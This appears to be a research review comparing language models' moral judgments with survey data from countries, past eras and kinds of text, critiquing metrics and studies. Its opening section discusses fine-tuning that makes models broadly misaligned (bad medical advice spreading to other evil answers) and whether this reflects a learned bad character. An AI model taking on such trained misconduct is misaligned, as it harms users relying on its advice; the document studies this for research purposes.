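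A correlation across people also isn't exactly equivalent to transfer in a model. Lying and stealing may be correlated because selfish people do both, even if starting one never leads anyone to start the other. The closest human equivalent to transfer would be an experiment that led people into one kind of misconduct and then checked for others, which would be hard to justify if the misconduct were serious.

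### Bad characters or similar texts

If a full transfer matrix did resemble human misconduct, the model might have learned that people who do one bad thing tend to do others, so that training it on one kind of wrong makes it imitate a generally bad person. It might instead have learned only that certain texts resemble each other, so that changing how it writes one kind of text also changes how it writes similar ones.

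Changing the form of the training data separates these explanations, because a person who gives dangerous medical advice is just as bad if the advice is written as computer code. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice in their training sets, and the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. They also compared directions for misalignment in the retrained models. In a Qwen model, the direction from bad medical advice had a cosine of .80 with the direction from unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, but only .46 with the direction from the same medical advice written as code. Form mattered more than wrongdoing here, which is the best evidence for the textual explanation, though a good deal of misalignment remained after the change of form.

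Li and colleagues' other argument against a bad character is less convincing. In retrained models, they found a strong relation between a prompt's distance from the training data and how evil the answer was, but they found no consistent relation in models told to act evil. The correlations for the instructed models averaged −.08 but ranged from −.66 to .69. For OLMo, the instruction produced almost the same correlation as retraining did (−.66 and −.65). Bad people also behave worse in some situations than in others. Someone who cheats patients may be most dishonest in situations that resemble a consultation, so misconduct that decreases with distance from the training data is compatible with a learned character.

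A sharper test would use pairs of offences for which the two explanations predict different results. The same people may often commit two offences that are described in very different terms, while other offences are described similarly but committed by different people. If the model has learned about character, transfer should be stronger within the first kind of pair. Researchers could also keep the harmful text and change the apparent intention behind it. Betley and colleagues attribute the spread partly to the intention implied by the training data, whereas a purely textual explanation gives intention no special role.

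The explanations overlap. If dishonest people write in similar ways about different things, a model could learn about their character by learning which texts are alike. The partial correlation used earlier for survey tables can test whether patterns of human misconduct still predict transfer after accounting for similarity of wording. The test needs a transfer matrix whose rows and columns are kinds of wrong, and records of which of those wrongs the same people commit, preferably from several countries. Lulla and colleagues come closest, with both retrained models and human participants, but they describe similar trends in the two and don't compute a score.

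## Comparing models with countries

Most claims that a language model has the values of a particular country come from cultural-alignment evaluations, which test how closely a model's answers match survey answers from different countries. A researcher takes a survey question, such as whether divorce can be justified on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always), and asks the model to reply with a number. The researcher does this for many questions, usually several times each, and compares the model's averages with each country's. If $m_q$ and $h_q$ are the two averages on question $q$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a common score is the mean squared difference over all $Q$ questions:

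$$\text{MSD}=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q}(m_q-h_q)^2$$

If a country averages 7 on divorce and the model averages 8, the rescaled difference is 1/9, and the question contributes .012. For comparison, Libovický (2026) used the World Values Survey to calculate how far countries differ from each other in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*. The United States and Britain differ by .009, and Germany and Iran by .069.

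Some evaluations instead correlate the model's averages with a country's across questions. A model can then score 1 even if it judges every act two points more harshly than people do. Others compare all the answers people gave, usually with the Wasserstein distance. For a question with $K$ ordered options, it is

$$W=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\lvert F_m(k)-F_h(k)\rvert$$

where $F(k)$ is the share of answers at option $k$ or below. This score would catch a model that always answers 5 in a country where half the people answer 1 and half answer 9, although the averages are the same.

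### Rich Western countries match best

In *Which Humans?*, an early evaluation of this kind, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) put World Values Survey questions to OpenAI's GPT, drew 1,000 answers per question, and compared them with answers from 94,278 people in 65 nations on 262 variables. GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, and then to a group that included Canada, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. It was furthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. They also measured GPT's similarity to each nation by correlating its answers with the national averages across all the variables. Across the 49 nations with a cultural distance score, this similarity correlates at −.70 with cultural distance from the United States.

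The distance score comes from World Values Survey answers, so any model that answered roughly like an American would produce a strong negative correlation. The correlation of −.70 therefore shows which populations GPT's answers resemble, but not why they resemble them. Similarity to GPT correlates even more strongly with income per person (.85) than with cultural distance, though over a different set of nations. GPT can also be closest to Americans without being close to them. On two of the 20 largest dimensions of the data, it was an outlier among the human populations.

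In *Whose Values Prevail?*, Qi, Papyshev and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 Instruct with people in 64 countries on 47 questions about social values, and examined each WEIRD characteristic separately. In an analysis that included all five, national income best predicted a close match, followed by being Western. Education, industrialization and democracy did not measurably improve the prediction. The model also matched East Asian countries and Russia fairly well, so "Western" poorly describes the countries whose answers it resembled.

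More recent studies often place models on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (tolerance, participation and quality of life). *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ten survey indicators behind the map, including the importance of God, respect for authority, national pride, and views on abortion and homosexuality. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), the two axes explain about 71% of the variance between societies.

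*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023, later updated) found that five versions of GPT released from 2020 to 2024 all resembled English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Newer models haven't moved far from these countries. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. When Gemma 4 was told to answer as a typical human, its answers placed it among the Catholic European countries.

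The evidence on Chinese models is mixed. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) found that an older version of Alibaba's Qwen was less aligned with WEIRD countries than GPT-3.5 was. But Libovický found that the averages of Qwen 2.5 were closest to China under only some conditions. Of six countries, China was the nearest when the model answered in English with only a number, but Britain was the nearest when it reasoned before answering.

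### Asking in a country's own language

A model that learned Egyptian morality from Arabic text might express it when asked in Arabic. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested this idea with gpt-4o-mini, an OpenAI model now several generations old. They used 13 questions about whether an act can be justified, which the World Values Survey and the European Values Study word identically. They asked each question ten times in every language the surveys used, without naming a country, and averaged the answers. For a country with several languages, they weighted the averages by each language's share of the survey interviews. For Switzerland, the German answers count for 70% of the model's score, the French for 25% and the Italian for 5%.

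The model's answers varied between languages, but they didn't reliably match the views of the people who speak them. Measured by correlation, the match was best for English-speaking and Western European countries and weaker elsewhere. Correlation may exaggerate this gap, because in a country where people condemn nearly all 13 acts, the averages for the acts lie close together and small errors lower the correlation a good deal. The average difference between the model's answers and people's doesn't have this problem, and it shows the same pattern.

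Vicario and colleagues also calculated the distance between each pair of countries in the surveys and in the model's answers. WEIRD and other countries tended to be closer together in the model's answers than in the surveys. Distances within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly, except between countries that share a language.

Part of this result follows from the design. Because the prompts didn't name a country, the model gave the same answers for all twelve Latin American countries and territories where every interview was in Spanish, and identical answers for Brazil and Portugal. English makes up 86% of Kenya's score, which moves it towards Britain and Australia regardless of what the model has learned about Kenyans. Shared languages can't explain all of the shrinking, since many non-WEIRD countries share no language with a WEIRD one, but an analysis without the shared languages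 would show how much remains.

The model's errors also differ by type of act. The researchers grouped acts for which the difference between the survey and the model varied in a similar way across countries:

| Group | Acts | The model compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-civic norms | Claiming undeserved benefits, avoiding fares, cheating on taxes, taking bribes | Harsher in most countries, with almost no variation between countries |
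| Personal and bioethical morality | Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Near WEIRD levels everywhere, so probably more permissive than people in other countries |
| Public and social order | Suicide, prostitution, the death penalty | More permissive than people outside WEIRD countries, with mixed results inside them |
| Political violence | One question | Generally more permissive, with more variation between countries |

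The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the second result. It says the model is more restrictive than people outside WEIRD countries on personal and bioethical acts, but it also says that the model's answers cluster around WEIRD levels and that people in WEIRD countries accept these acts more. The first statement is almost certainly an error. The appendix defines each difference as the survey average minus the model's, so the negative values in this group mean the model is more permissive, but the passage on anti-civic norms uses the opposite sign convention. The third result is also uncertain, because the discussion section says there was no strong distortion along cultural lines for those acts.

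The model condemns bribery and fare-dodging almost totally, and its answers about money barely vary from one language to another, so they are a poor basis for studying correlations with its answers about sex.

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of language on 13 open models, including recent versions of Qwen and Gemma. On moral dilemmas that people had judged in their own language, the models agreed most with English speakers, at .75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with .62 for Chinese speakers, .47 for Arabic speakers and .32 for Hindi speakers. The models also did slightly better in English than in Chinese on a set of dilemmas written and judged in Chinese.

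The low scores may have causes other than different values. If half the acts in a set are permissible, a model that always gives the same verdict scores about .33, roughly the Hindi figure, so the models may have failed to do the task in Hindi. The researchers' other results are more informative about values. In five of the six languages, the model they examined most closely gave mainly utilitarian reasoning, judging acts by their consequences. The links between moral foundations and verdicts differed by language but rarely matched those that surveys find among each language's speakers.

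### Naming the country

A more direct approach is to tell the model to answer as an average person from a particular country. This usually improves the match with that country, but how much varies between studies. In Qi and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5, naming the country improved the match only a little, and the model still matched rich and Western countries best. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment* found that, for later GPT models, naming the country improved the match for 71–81% of countries and territories.

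Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, used newer models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.8), OpenAI (GPT-5.5), Google (Gemini 3.6 Flash) and Alibaba (Qwen3.6-Plus). They asked each model how a country's people would divide between the possible answers. The models generally placed the 40 countries close to their most recent positions on the cultural map, though several years behind. Abels and colleagues, by contrast, found that models consistently stopped short of the named country's position. The results may differ because Abels and colleagues asked models to play one average member of a population rather than estimate how it divides. The choice of countries may also matter, since nine of the ten in their main test lie on the outer edge of the map, where any pull towards the middle is easiest to see.

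Both approaches are open to the objection that the model is describing a culture's judgments rather than sharing them. A historian can describe Victorian views on divorce without holding them, and a model can accurately predict Egyptian answers without judging anything as Egyptians do. The objection applies even to some prompts that name no country. Daryani and colleagues' neutral version asked about "a population of adults", and Qi and colleagues told the model to act as an average person in an unspecified country. Answers to these prompts show what the model treats as typical, which may differ from the judgments it gives users who ask for advice.

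A claim that a model "has" a country's morality should come from prompts without any role, like those Vicario and colleagues used. Prompts that assign a role instead test what the model knows about a culture. That knowledge matters too, because a model could use it when a user's situation calls for it. But a model may know a country's average views without knowing how they correlate. For example, it may know that Egyptians are on average strict about divorce without knowing whether those who are strictest about divorce are also the strictest about bribery.

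Other research tests whether models exaggerate or understate the differences between countries. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) measured the probabilities that five small, old models assigned to sentences such as "People in Japan believe divorce is wrong". Across countries, the scores had a variance of .004 to .021, depending on the model, compared with .075 in the World Values Survey. But sentence probabilities and survey ratings have no common scale, so the ratio of the variances depends on how researchers convert one to the other.

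The survey figure is doubtful too, because the researchers replaced missing answers with 0 before averaging, on a scale that starts at 1. If a fifth of a country's respondents don't answer and the rest average 5, the country's score becomes 4. If a country's survey left out a question, the country scores 0 on it. This makes countries look more different than they are, especially on sensitive topics.

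Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, treated missing answers the same way. They correlated model scores with survey averages across all combinations of country and topic. The correlation was .44 for Gemma 2 9B but only .04 for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, and −.08 for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. GPT-4o did much better than most, though the researchers asked it for a rating directly because they couldn't obtain its probabilities. A model could get a high correlation of this kind without capturing any cultural differences, just by rating bribery as worse than divorce for every country, because people nearly everywhere judge it more harshly.

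### Wording, forced choices and subgroups

Critics object that a model's survey answers depend too much on how the researcher asks. Libovický's results with Mistral 7B, a small French model, are an example. When the model reasoned in English before answering and always chose the most likely next word, its mean squared difference from the United States was .188, nearly three times the largest difference between any two of the six countries. When it chose words with some randomness and Libovický averaged over many runs, the difference fell to .022, about the same as between Germany and the Czech Republic. The nearest country also changed, from China to the United States.

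Some of that change is to be expected when a single answer is compared with a national average, which is a reason to average over many runs. Researchers can also average over wordings. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) repeats the cultural-map test with ten versions of the general instructions in each of several tones, using survey data from 88 countries. Daryani and colleagues cite a study by Liu and colleagues in which stated answer distributions hardly changed with the prompt (correlations above .96). Wording may therefore matter less when a model estimates how a whole population would answer, but asking for such estimates is also the method most open to the objection that the model is only describing a culture.

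Survey prompts also force a choice. Zhou and colleagues ended their prompt with the start of an answer, worded as what one would choose if one had to select an option. A model that would normally discuss both sides of abortion has to give a number, which may be a poor guide to the advice it gives. Allowing models to decline would be more realistic, but refusals cause their own problem. Qi and colleagues chose an older model partly because newer ones such as GPT-4 refused more often, so their results describe a model that was willing to answer. Forcing a choice is most a problem for claims about how models behave in ordinary conversations. It matters less for comparisons between countries, since respondents in every country also had to choose from the same options.

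National averages can hide large differences within a country, so researchers can compare full answer distributions or smaller groups instead. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) uses the European Social Survey to separate the influence of country from that of other characteristics. The survey records respondents' social backgrounds in 29 European countries and Israel.

Abels and colleagues went further by turning individual respondents' answers to the map's questions into short descriptions of their values. They gave these descriptions to the models and tested them on other survey questions. In most cases this reduced the error more than naming a country or giving a person's demographic details, with the largest gains for countries such as Ghana. Once a description included a person's values, adding nationality changed little. Part of the improvement comes from giving the model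 real answers to related questions, so it doesn't show that the model could already predict what Ghanaians think. But the results suggest that nationality is a proxy for differences that researchers can measure more directly.

### Matching averages without matching correlations

Nearly all these evaluations score one question at a time, so they can't show whether a model connects moral judgments as a country's people do. In the following invented case, people in two countries either condemn or accept divorce and tax cheating:

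| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Condemn both | 40% | 25% |
| Condemn only divorce | 10% | 25% |
| Condemn only tax cheating | 10% | 25% |
| Accept both | 40% | 25% |
| Correlation between the two judgments | .60 | 0 |

In both countries, half the people condemn divorce and half condemn tax cheating. A model that condemns each act half the time therefore matches both countries perfectly, on the averages and on the full distribution of answers to each question. But the correlation between the two judgments is quite different in each country, and we can't tell from these scores which country the model resembles.

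Averages limit correlations when nearly everyone agrees about an act. If 95% of people condemn bribery and 50% condemn divorce, the correlation between the two judgments can't be higher than .23, so a model that matches those averages can't have a correlation far above the human one. For acts that divide people, the averages allow almost any correlation.

A position on the cultural map doesn't solve the problem, even though researchers originally found the map's axes by studying correlations. In Daryani and colleagues' version, a country's or model's position on each axis is

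$$D=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}s_j\,\frac{x_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

where $x_j$ is its average on component $j$, $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation among survey respondents, and $s_j$ is +1 or −1, depending on which end of the axis agreement points to. The model supplies only the averages $x_j$, while the grouping of the questions comes from people. Errors can also cancel. A model that is too accepting of abortion but expresses too much national pride could still land in the right place.

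Correcting the spread of a model's answers can move its correlations further from the human ones. Abels and colleagues adjusted each simulated person's answer probabilities so that the answers varied about as much as people's do, without changing the average. If a simulated person's answers to two questions are drawn independently, this adjustment adds variance to each question but no covariance between them. Doubling both variances would then halve the correlation. Weakening the correlations would help where they were too strong, as in the simulated employees that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė studied, but would widen the gap where they were already too weak.

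Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, measured the gap between the two kinds of match. They used Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, to imitate ten groups, including Germans, Latin Americans, women and conservatives. They either described the group in the prompt or used OpinionGPT, a set of versions of Phi-3 fine-tuned on Reddit posts by members of each group. For both people and models, they calculated each group's average answer to each of 175 World Values Survey questions and correlated every pair of questions across the ten groups. They then compared the models' correlations with the people's.

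OpinionGPT was better at matching the groups' answers, but its pattern score on the correlations was .09, compared with .16 for the prompts. Two random halves of the human data matched each other at .999, so noise in the survey doesn't explain the low scores. A model, at least a small one, can therefore match groups' answers better while matching the correlations worse. The study can't show which country the model resembles, because it correlates group averages, not the answers of individuals within a country.

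### Comparing correlation tables from six countries

Libovický compared the correlations in models' answers with those in countries' answers, which the other studies did not do. He took 143 World Values Survey questions on many topics and correlated every pair across respondents, separately for the United States, Britain, the Czech Republic, Germany, Iran and China. He gave the same questionnaire to four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3, Mistral, EuroLLM and Qwen 2.5) in English, German and Czech. Each model answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation, either with numbers only or with reasoning before each number. Libovický treated each run as a respondent and correlated the answers across runs. The distance between a model's correlation table and a country's, which he calls self-correlation distance, is based on the squared differences between their entries, much like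 the root-mean-square difference described earlier.

Models that matched a population's averages well often matched its correlations poorly. When reasoning in English, Mistral had the averages closest to the American ones (.022), but its correlations were 1.62 away from the American ones, while no two countries were more than .95 apart. Llama's averages under the same conditions were a worse match (.059), but its correlations were closer (1.29). Over all conditions, the two kinds of error correlated at −.39, so a better match on one tended to go with a worse match on the other. The correlation was −.66 for Mistral and −.37 for Llama, but slightly positive for Qwen and EuroLLM.

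Libovický's full results cover 24 combinations of model, language and prompt. The correlations between a model's answers are closest to China's in 13 combinations, Britain's in nine and Iran's in two. They are never closest to those of the United States, although the model's average answers are often closest to those of the United States or Britain. Taken at face value, this would mean that some models answer like Westerners, but their answers correlate with each other the way Chinese people's do.

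A simpler explanation is that the distance mostly reflects how strong the correlations are overall. Libovický measured this strength with a norm, which is larger when a table's correlations are further from zero. The norm is 1.06 for Iran, 1.11 for Germany and 1.13 for China, but 1.54 to 1.66 for the other three countries. A table of zeros, with no moral structure, would be nearest to Iran because Iran's correlations are the weakest. The same effect appears when human populations are compared with each other. Germany is closer to Iran (.66) than to Britain (.72) by self-correlation distance, even though Germany and Iran have the most different averages of any two countries in the study.

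The same rule holds almost perfectly for the models. The model's norm is at least 2.64 in all nine combinations where Britain comes closest, and at most 2.76 in all 15 where China or Iran does. The norm alone therefore predicts the nearest country fairly well, without any information about which questions the model connects. So the results don't show that any of the models has a Chinese pattern of correlations.

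A pattern score, which ignores the overall strength of the correlations, would be a better test. It can't be calculated from the published norms and distances, because the two don't seem to be on the same scale. Mistral's norm when reasoning in English is 2.80 and China's is 1.13, so their tables should be at least 1.67 apart, but the published distance is 1.58. The mismatch could come from questions that a model answered identically in every run, since their correlations are undefined and the two calculations may have handled them differently. Libovický has published the code, so other researchers can repeat the runs and calculate the pattern score.

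Even then, treating runs as people would cause problems. For example, Mistral and EuroLLM could show strong correlations because their answers stay consistent with earlier ones in the same conversation. Libovický's tables also include subjects such as work and national pride, so a researcher studying moral correlations should use only the questions about whether an act can be justified.

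## Comparing models with past eras and kinds of text

Language models learn from text, so a model's moral correlations may match those in a body of writing more closely than those of any living population. A model could link disloyalty and impurity the way nineteenth-century novels or Reddit posts do, even if people in no country link them that way today.

### How text differs from the people behind it

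Few people write much, and fewer publish. Writers also choose subjects that seem worth writing about, so a newspaper covers a minister who took a bribe but not the thousands of officials who didn't.

Even perfectly representative writers would leave a different record from a survey, because texts show which wrongs people mention together. If shares $p_x$ and $p_y$ of texts mention two wrongs and a share $p_{xy}$ mentions both, the correlation between the two mentions is

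$$\phi=\frac{p_{xy}-p_x\,p_y}{\sqrt{p_x(1-p_x)\,p_y(1-p_y)}}$$

Suppose that 20 of 100 texts mention cheating, 20 mention impurity and 16 mention both. Then φ = (.16 − .04)/.16 = .75. The writers could still belong to population B from the first section, whose ratings of cheating and impurity are unrelated. For instance, stories about adultery often mention both, regardless of how seriously the writer takes either one.

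Verdicts are closer to what surveys measure. Suppose 50 texts judge both divorce and bribery: 20 condemn both, 20 accept both, 5 condemn only divorce and 5 condemn only bribery. The verdicts on the two then correlate at .60. This could approximate the correlation across people only if those who write about both subjects are typical, but many of them may be preachers or campaigners.

A model can learn from both co-mentions and verdicts. Co-mentions probably affect the directions in its activations more than verdicts do, because those directions depend heavily on subject matter. Verdicts probably have more effect on its answers when it role-plays a person described to it. The same model's activations could therefore resemble a body of text while its role-played answers resemble a population.

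### When the links form during training

Ai2 has published 37 early versions of OLMo-2 1B, saved every 1,000 training steps. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes for the six foundations on each version and averaged the cosines between their directions over layers 6 to 15:

| Training step | Average cosine | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .06 | .51 |
| 1,000 | .18 | .73 |
| 2,000 | .31 | .87 |
| 5,000 | .34 | .97 |
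| 36,000 | .29 | about .97 |

The links form within the first few thousand steps and then loosen slightly, all before any instruction tuning.

Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model first finds the layout of the foundations and then refines it. But an average of 15 cosines can stay the same while individual pairs change places. Part of the early rise could also come from the probes becoming less noisy. If each estimated direction has a cosine of $c$ with the true one, and the errors are independent, then

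$$\cos_{\text{measured}}\approx c^2\cos_{\text{true}}$$

A constant true cosine of .50 would appear as .18 when $c$ = .60 and as .34 when $c$ = .82. Noise is less likely to explain the later decline, because probe accuracy didn't fall.

The paper attributes the arrangement of the foundations to corpus statistics, but Reblitz-Richardson inferred this without measuring how the foundations occur together in the training text. The arrangement is similar in two architectures, which makes architecture an unlikely source. But all the models learned from comparable text, so the study didn't test whether different text would change the arrangement. The test sentences are another possible source, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote them and may describe some foundations in similar scenes. Ai2 publishes its training data, so researchers could count how often each of the 15 pairs of foundations is mentioned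 together and compare the counts with the 15 cosines.

### Models trained only on old text

Several teams have trained models from scratch on text from before a cut-off date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares English models whose cut-offs range from 1875 to 1930. Others include a Polish model trained on text from before 1918 (*Wieszcz-XIX*, 2026) and a Classical Chinese model with a cut-off of 1840 (*Lüshi-1840*, 2026). The largest English model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026).

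The most direct moral comparison is *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 12 questions from old Gallup polls and the General Social Survey, an American survey that began in 1972. The subjects include married women's paid work, contraception, interracial marriage and the death penalty. The researchers turned each question into an unfinished sentence without moral vocabulary and drew 25 completions each from talkie and GPT-5.5. The two models' completions fell on opposite sides of 10 of the 12 questions.

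Yakura and colleagues chose contested questions, and when selecting from the General Social Survey, they favoured subjects on which opinion had changed. The 10 of 12 result therefore doesn't measure how much the two models differ on morality in general. The study also reports each model's usual verdict on each question, so it gives no correlations between judgements of different wrongs.

Talkie's verdicts matched majority opinion on five of eight questions, based on the oldest available Gallup poll for each. Random guessing would do at least that well 36% of the time. The polls date from 1936 to 1969, so a disagreement could mean that opinion changed after 1930, that writers in 1930 disagreed with the public, or that the model doesn't reflect its training text.

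For earlier populations, even this check is impossible. Gallup's polls began in 1935, and historians know what people thought before then mostly from what some of them wrote. As Yakura and colleagues note, surviving texts over-represent literate and well-connected people, and archiving, digitization and text recognition filter the texts further. A model that perfectly matched its 1930 corpus could still be a poor guide to what factory workers thought that year.

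Old text can also link wrongs through stock characters. When prompted with the period phrase for "the Jewish question in Galicia", a small version of *Wieszcz-XIX* produced an antisemitic stereotype of the time, a tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office. Texts that repeat this stereotype mention drunkenness and unfitness for office together, whether or not readers who condemn one most strongly also condemn the other.

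Asking a modern model to imitate the past is not a good substitute. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, finds that modern models exaggerate the features of old prose that differ most from today's, for instance by making female characters too pious. If a model makes every Victorian character strict about sex, obedience and religion alike, the correlations between purity and authority will depend on that exaggeration.

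### Moral words across the decades

Word counts give a longer record than surveys. Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam (2019), in *Twentieth century morality*, tracked 304 moral words in English-language books on Google Books from 1900 to 2007. They scaled each word's frequency so that its peak year equaled 100, averaged the words for each foundation, and correlated the yearly averages. The table's last column shows the correlations after removing each foundation's straight-line trend, calculated with the partial-correlation formula and the published correlations with calendar year. The values involving loyalty are approximate because loyalty words follow their trend so closely that rounding in the published figures affects the results.

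| Pair of foundations | Correlation across years | With trends removed |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty–purity | −.89 | −.3 |
| Loyalty–authority | −.28 | .35 |
| Authority–purity | .56 | .53 |
| Care–purity | .37 | .67 |
| Care–loyalty | .12 | .7 |
| Care–authority | .16 | .15 |

Neither column shows care as distinct from the three binding foundations. The correlation of −.89 comes mostly from loyalty words becoming more common over the century while purity words became rarer until about 1980. The table leaves out fairness because its words did not rise and fall in frequency together. When the researchers split them into random halves, the halves correlated at −.82.

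Each data point is a year, so these correlations are more like correlations across national averages than across people. Wheeler and colleagues suggest that the individualizing and binding groups may describe differences between individuals but not changes in a culture over time. The counts also don't show whether two kinds of words appear in the same book. Counts within passages for each decade would be more useful for comparison with a model.

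Word vectors come closer to this. A word's vector depends on the words that appear near it, so the vector for "slavery" changes when people write about slavery differently. In *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020) used vectors from successive periods to estimate whether writers treated a concept as a moral matter, whether they viewed it positively or negatively, and which moral dimension it involved. Their method traces attitudes to one concept at a time, but researchers could use the same vectors to build a table of links between moral foundations for each period, by averaging the vectors for each foundation's words and taking the cosines between the averages.

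The choice of words limits both methods. *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon* uses a newer dictionary with about 210 words per category, which should reduce noise. But the dictionary lists contemporary moral words, so it will miss those that have fallen out of use.

### Changes across survey waves

The World Values Survey has recorded people's own judgments since 1981, so researchers can study how those judgments change. *Global directions of change in moral norms* studies the direction in which opinion moves, using 18 moral questions that appear in at least two waves of that survey or its European counterpart, and 15 in another international survey programme. Researchers could use the same answers to check whether correlations have changed, by calculating them separately for each country and wave.

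Published results for a single wave give a starting point. *Alternative Systems* combines the questions on bribery, tax cheating, fare-dodging and undeserved benefits for 128,839 people in 83 countries, surveyed from 2017 to 2022. Cronbach's alpha for the four is .75. For $k$ questions with equal variances, alpha implies an average correlation of

$$\bar r=\frac{\alpha}{k-(k-1)\,\alpha}$$

or about .43, though this is for all the countries pooled and not within each one.

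A comparison of survey waves would also have to allow for changes in average opinion. Suppose that underlying attitudes to divorce and homosexuality are normally distributed and their correlation stays at .50. If 10% of people accept each, their yes-or-no answers correlate at about .25. If acceptance of each rises to 50%, the answers correlate at about .33, even though the underlying correlation hasn't changed. Researchers could easily mistake this increase for a stronger link between the two attitudes.

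With that correction, the survey waves could help to date a model's correlations. If those correlations matched the 1980s better than the 2020s in many countries, older text would be a plausible explanation. The survey doesn't go back far enough to test a match with 1930 or 1880.

### Which foundations occur together in different kinds of text

Researchers have labelled several large collections of text by moral foundation. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) describes collections of 35,108 tweets, 16,123 Reddit comments and about 230,000 argumentative texts. In *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022), at least three annotators labelled each comment. A comment can have several labels, so researchers can count how often foundations occur together.

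However, the labelling rules can greatly change these counts. To train a classifier, *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) counted a foundation as present in a Reddit comment if at least one annotator saw it. If three annotators each chose at random between loyalty and authority for an ambiguous comment, 75% of such comments would receive both labels under this rule, but none would under a majority rule. If each text could have only one of five equally common labels, every pair of foundations would correlate at −.25, whatever the texts contained.

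Length also affects how many moral concerns appear together in a text, since a tweet has little room for a second one and a long novel probably touches on every foundation. A fair comparison of tweets, news, fiction, law and scripture would need passages of equal length, labeled by the same annotators under the same rules.

Subject matter alone can create a link between moral concerns. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022) analyses a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others judge who was wrong. Posts about religion tend to use the language of both sanctity and loyalty, probably because religious conflicts often involve families and congregations. The posts and verdicts also differ in their moral language, so a model trained on the posts might learn different links from one trained on the verdicts.

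### Retraining one network on different texts

A more direct approach is to change the training text and measure the moral result. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, did this with a network that turns sentences into embeddings. They retrained it separately on news from three periods, books from three periods between 1510 and 1899, and a collection of scripture and national constitutions. They scored an action by asking ten questions, such as whether one should do it, and comparing how close the question $q$ was to a positive and a negative answer:

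$$\text{score}=\cos(q,\text{yes})-\cos(q,\text{no})$$

The rankings of actions changed greatly, but not always believably. Divorcing one's wife ranked 28th of about 125 actions after training on eighteenth-century books and 123rd after training on nineteenth-century ones. After training on books from 1510 to 1699, torturing a friend was among the five most approved actions, and going to church ranked only 110th, although much of what printers published in that period was religious.

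Twenty actions have published ranks for every collection. For these, the ranks from nineteenth-century books correlate at .77 with those from news of 2008–2009, but at −.14 with those from eighteenth-century books. The ranks from the two pre-1800 sets of books correlate with each other at .86. This suspicious break might reflect an abrupt change in English morality around 1800, but differences in the collections' size and printing could also explain it. The nineteenth-century collection has about 231 million sentences, and the eighteenth-century one has 3.4 million. Printers also used the long s (ſ) until about 1800, and text-recognition software often misreads it as f. The training text from the older books may therefore contain "fhould" more often than "should", a word that appears in the test questions.

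The network had already learned from modern text, including web forums and Wikipedia. After it was retrained on scripture and constitutions, travelling to Germany ranked second, although those texts never mention it. If moral links form as early in training as they seem to in OLMo-2, retraining a finished network is a poor way to find out where they come from. The study also ranks single actions, so it doesn't show whether two wrongs become more closely linked.

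### Same architecture, different text

Researchers could test where the links come from by training models with the same architecture on different texts and taking the same moral measurements from each. Talkie comes close to allowing this, because Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" on web text with the same architecture and amount of computation. They compared the two models on language understanding, numeracy and knowledge. Yakura and colleagues recommend the twin as a closer comparison than GPT-5.5 for their own experiment. The next step for moral correlations would be to extract the foundation directions from both base models, using sentences that readers would understand both in 1930 and today.

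A difference between the twins would show that training text matters, but not whether the era was responsible. Talkie's text is mostly print and includes patents and court decisions, while the twin's comes from the web. The quality of the text also differs. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, uncorrected machine transcriptions of old texts were only 30% as effective for training as human ones, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. If poor transcription makes the extracted directions noisier, it will lower talkie's cosines even if the moral links are just as strong. Some later text also got into talkie's training data, since its output includes information about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

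More comparisons would separate these causes:

| Models to compare | Main difference | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers from the 1920s and the 2020s | Era | Do moral links change over time? |
| Newspapers and novels from the same decade | Kind of text | Do journalists and novelists link different wrongs? |
| Clean text and the same text with transcription errors | Quality | How much do errors weaken the measured links? |
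| The same text with a different random start | Chance | How much do the measurements vary anyway? |
| The same text with and without passages that mention both wrongs | Co-mention | Does mentioning wrongs together link them in the model? |

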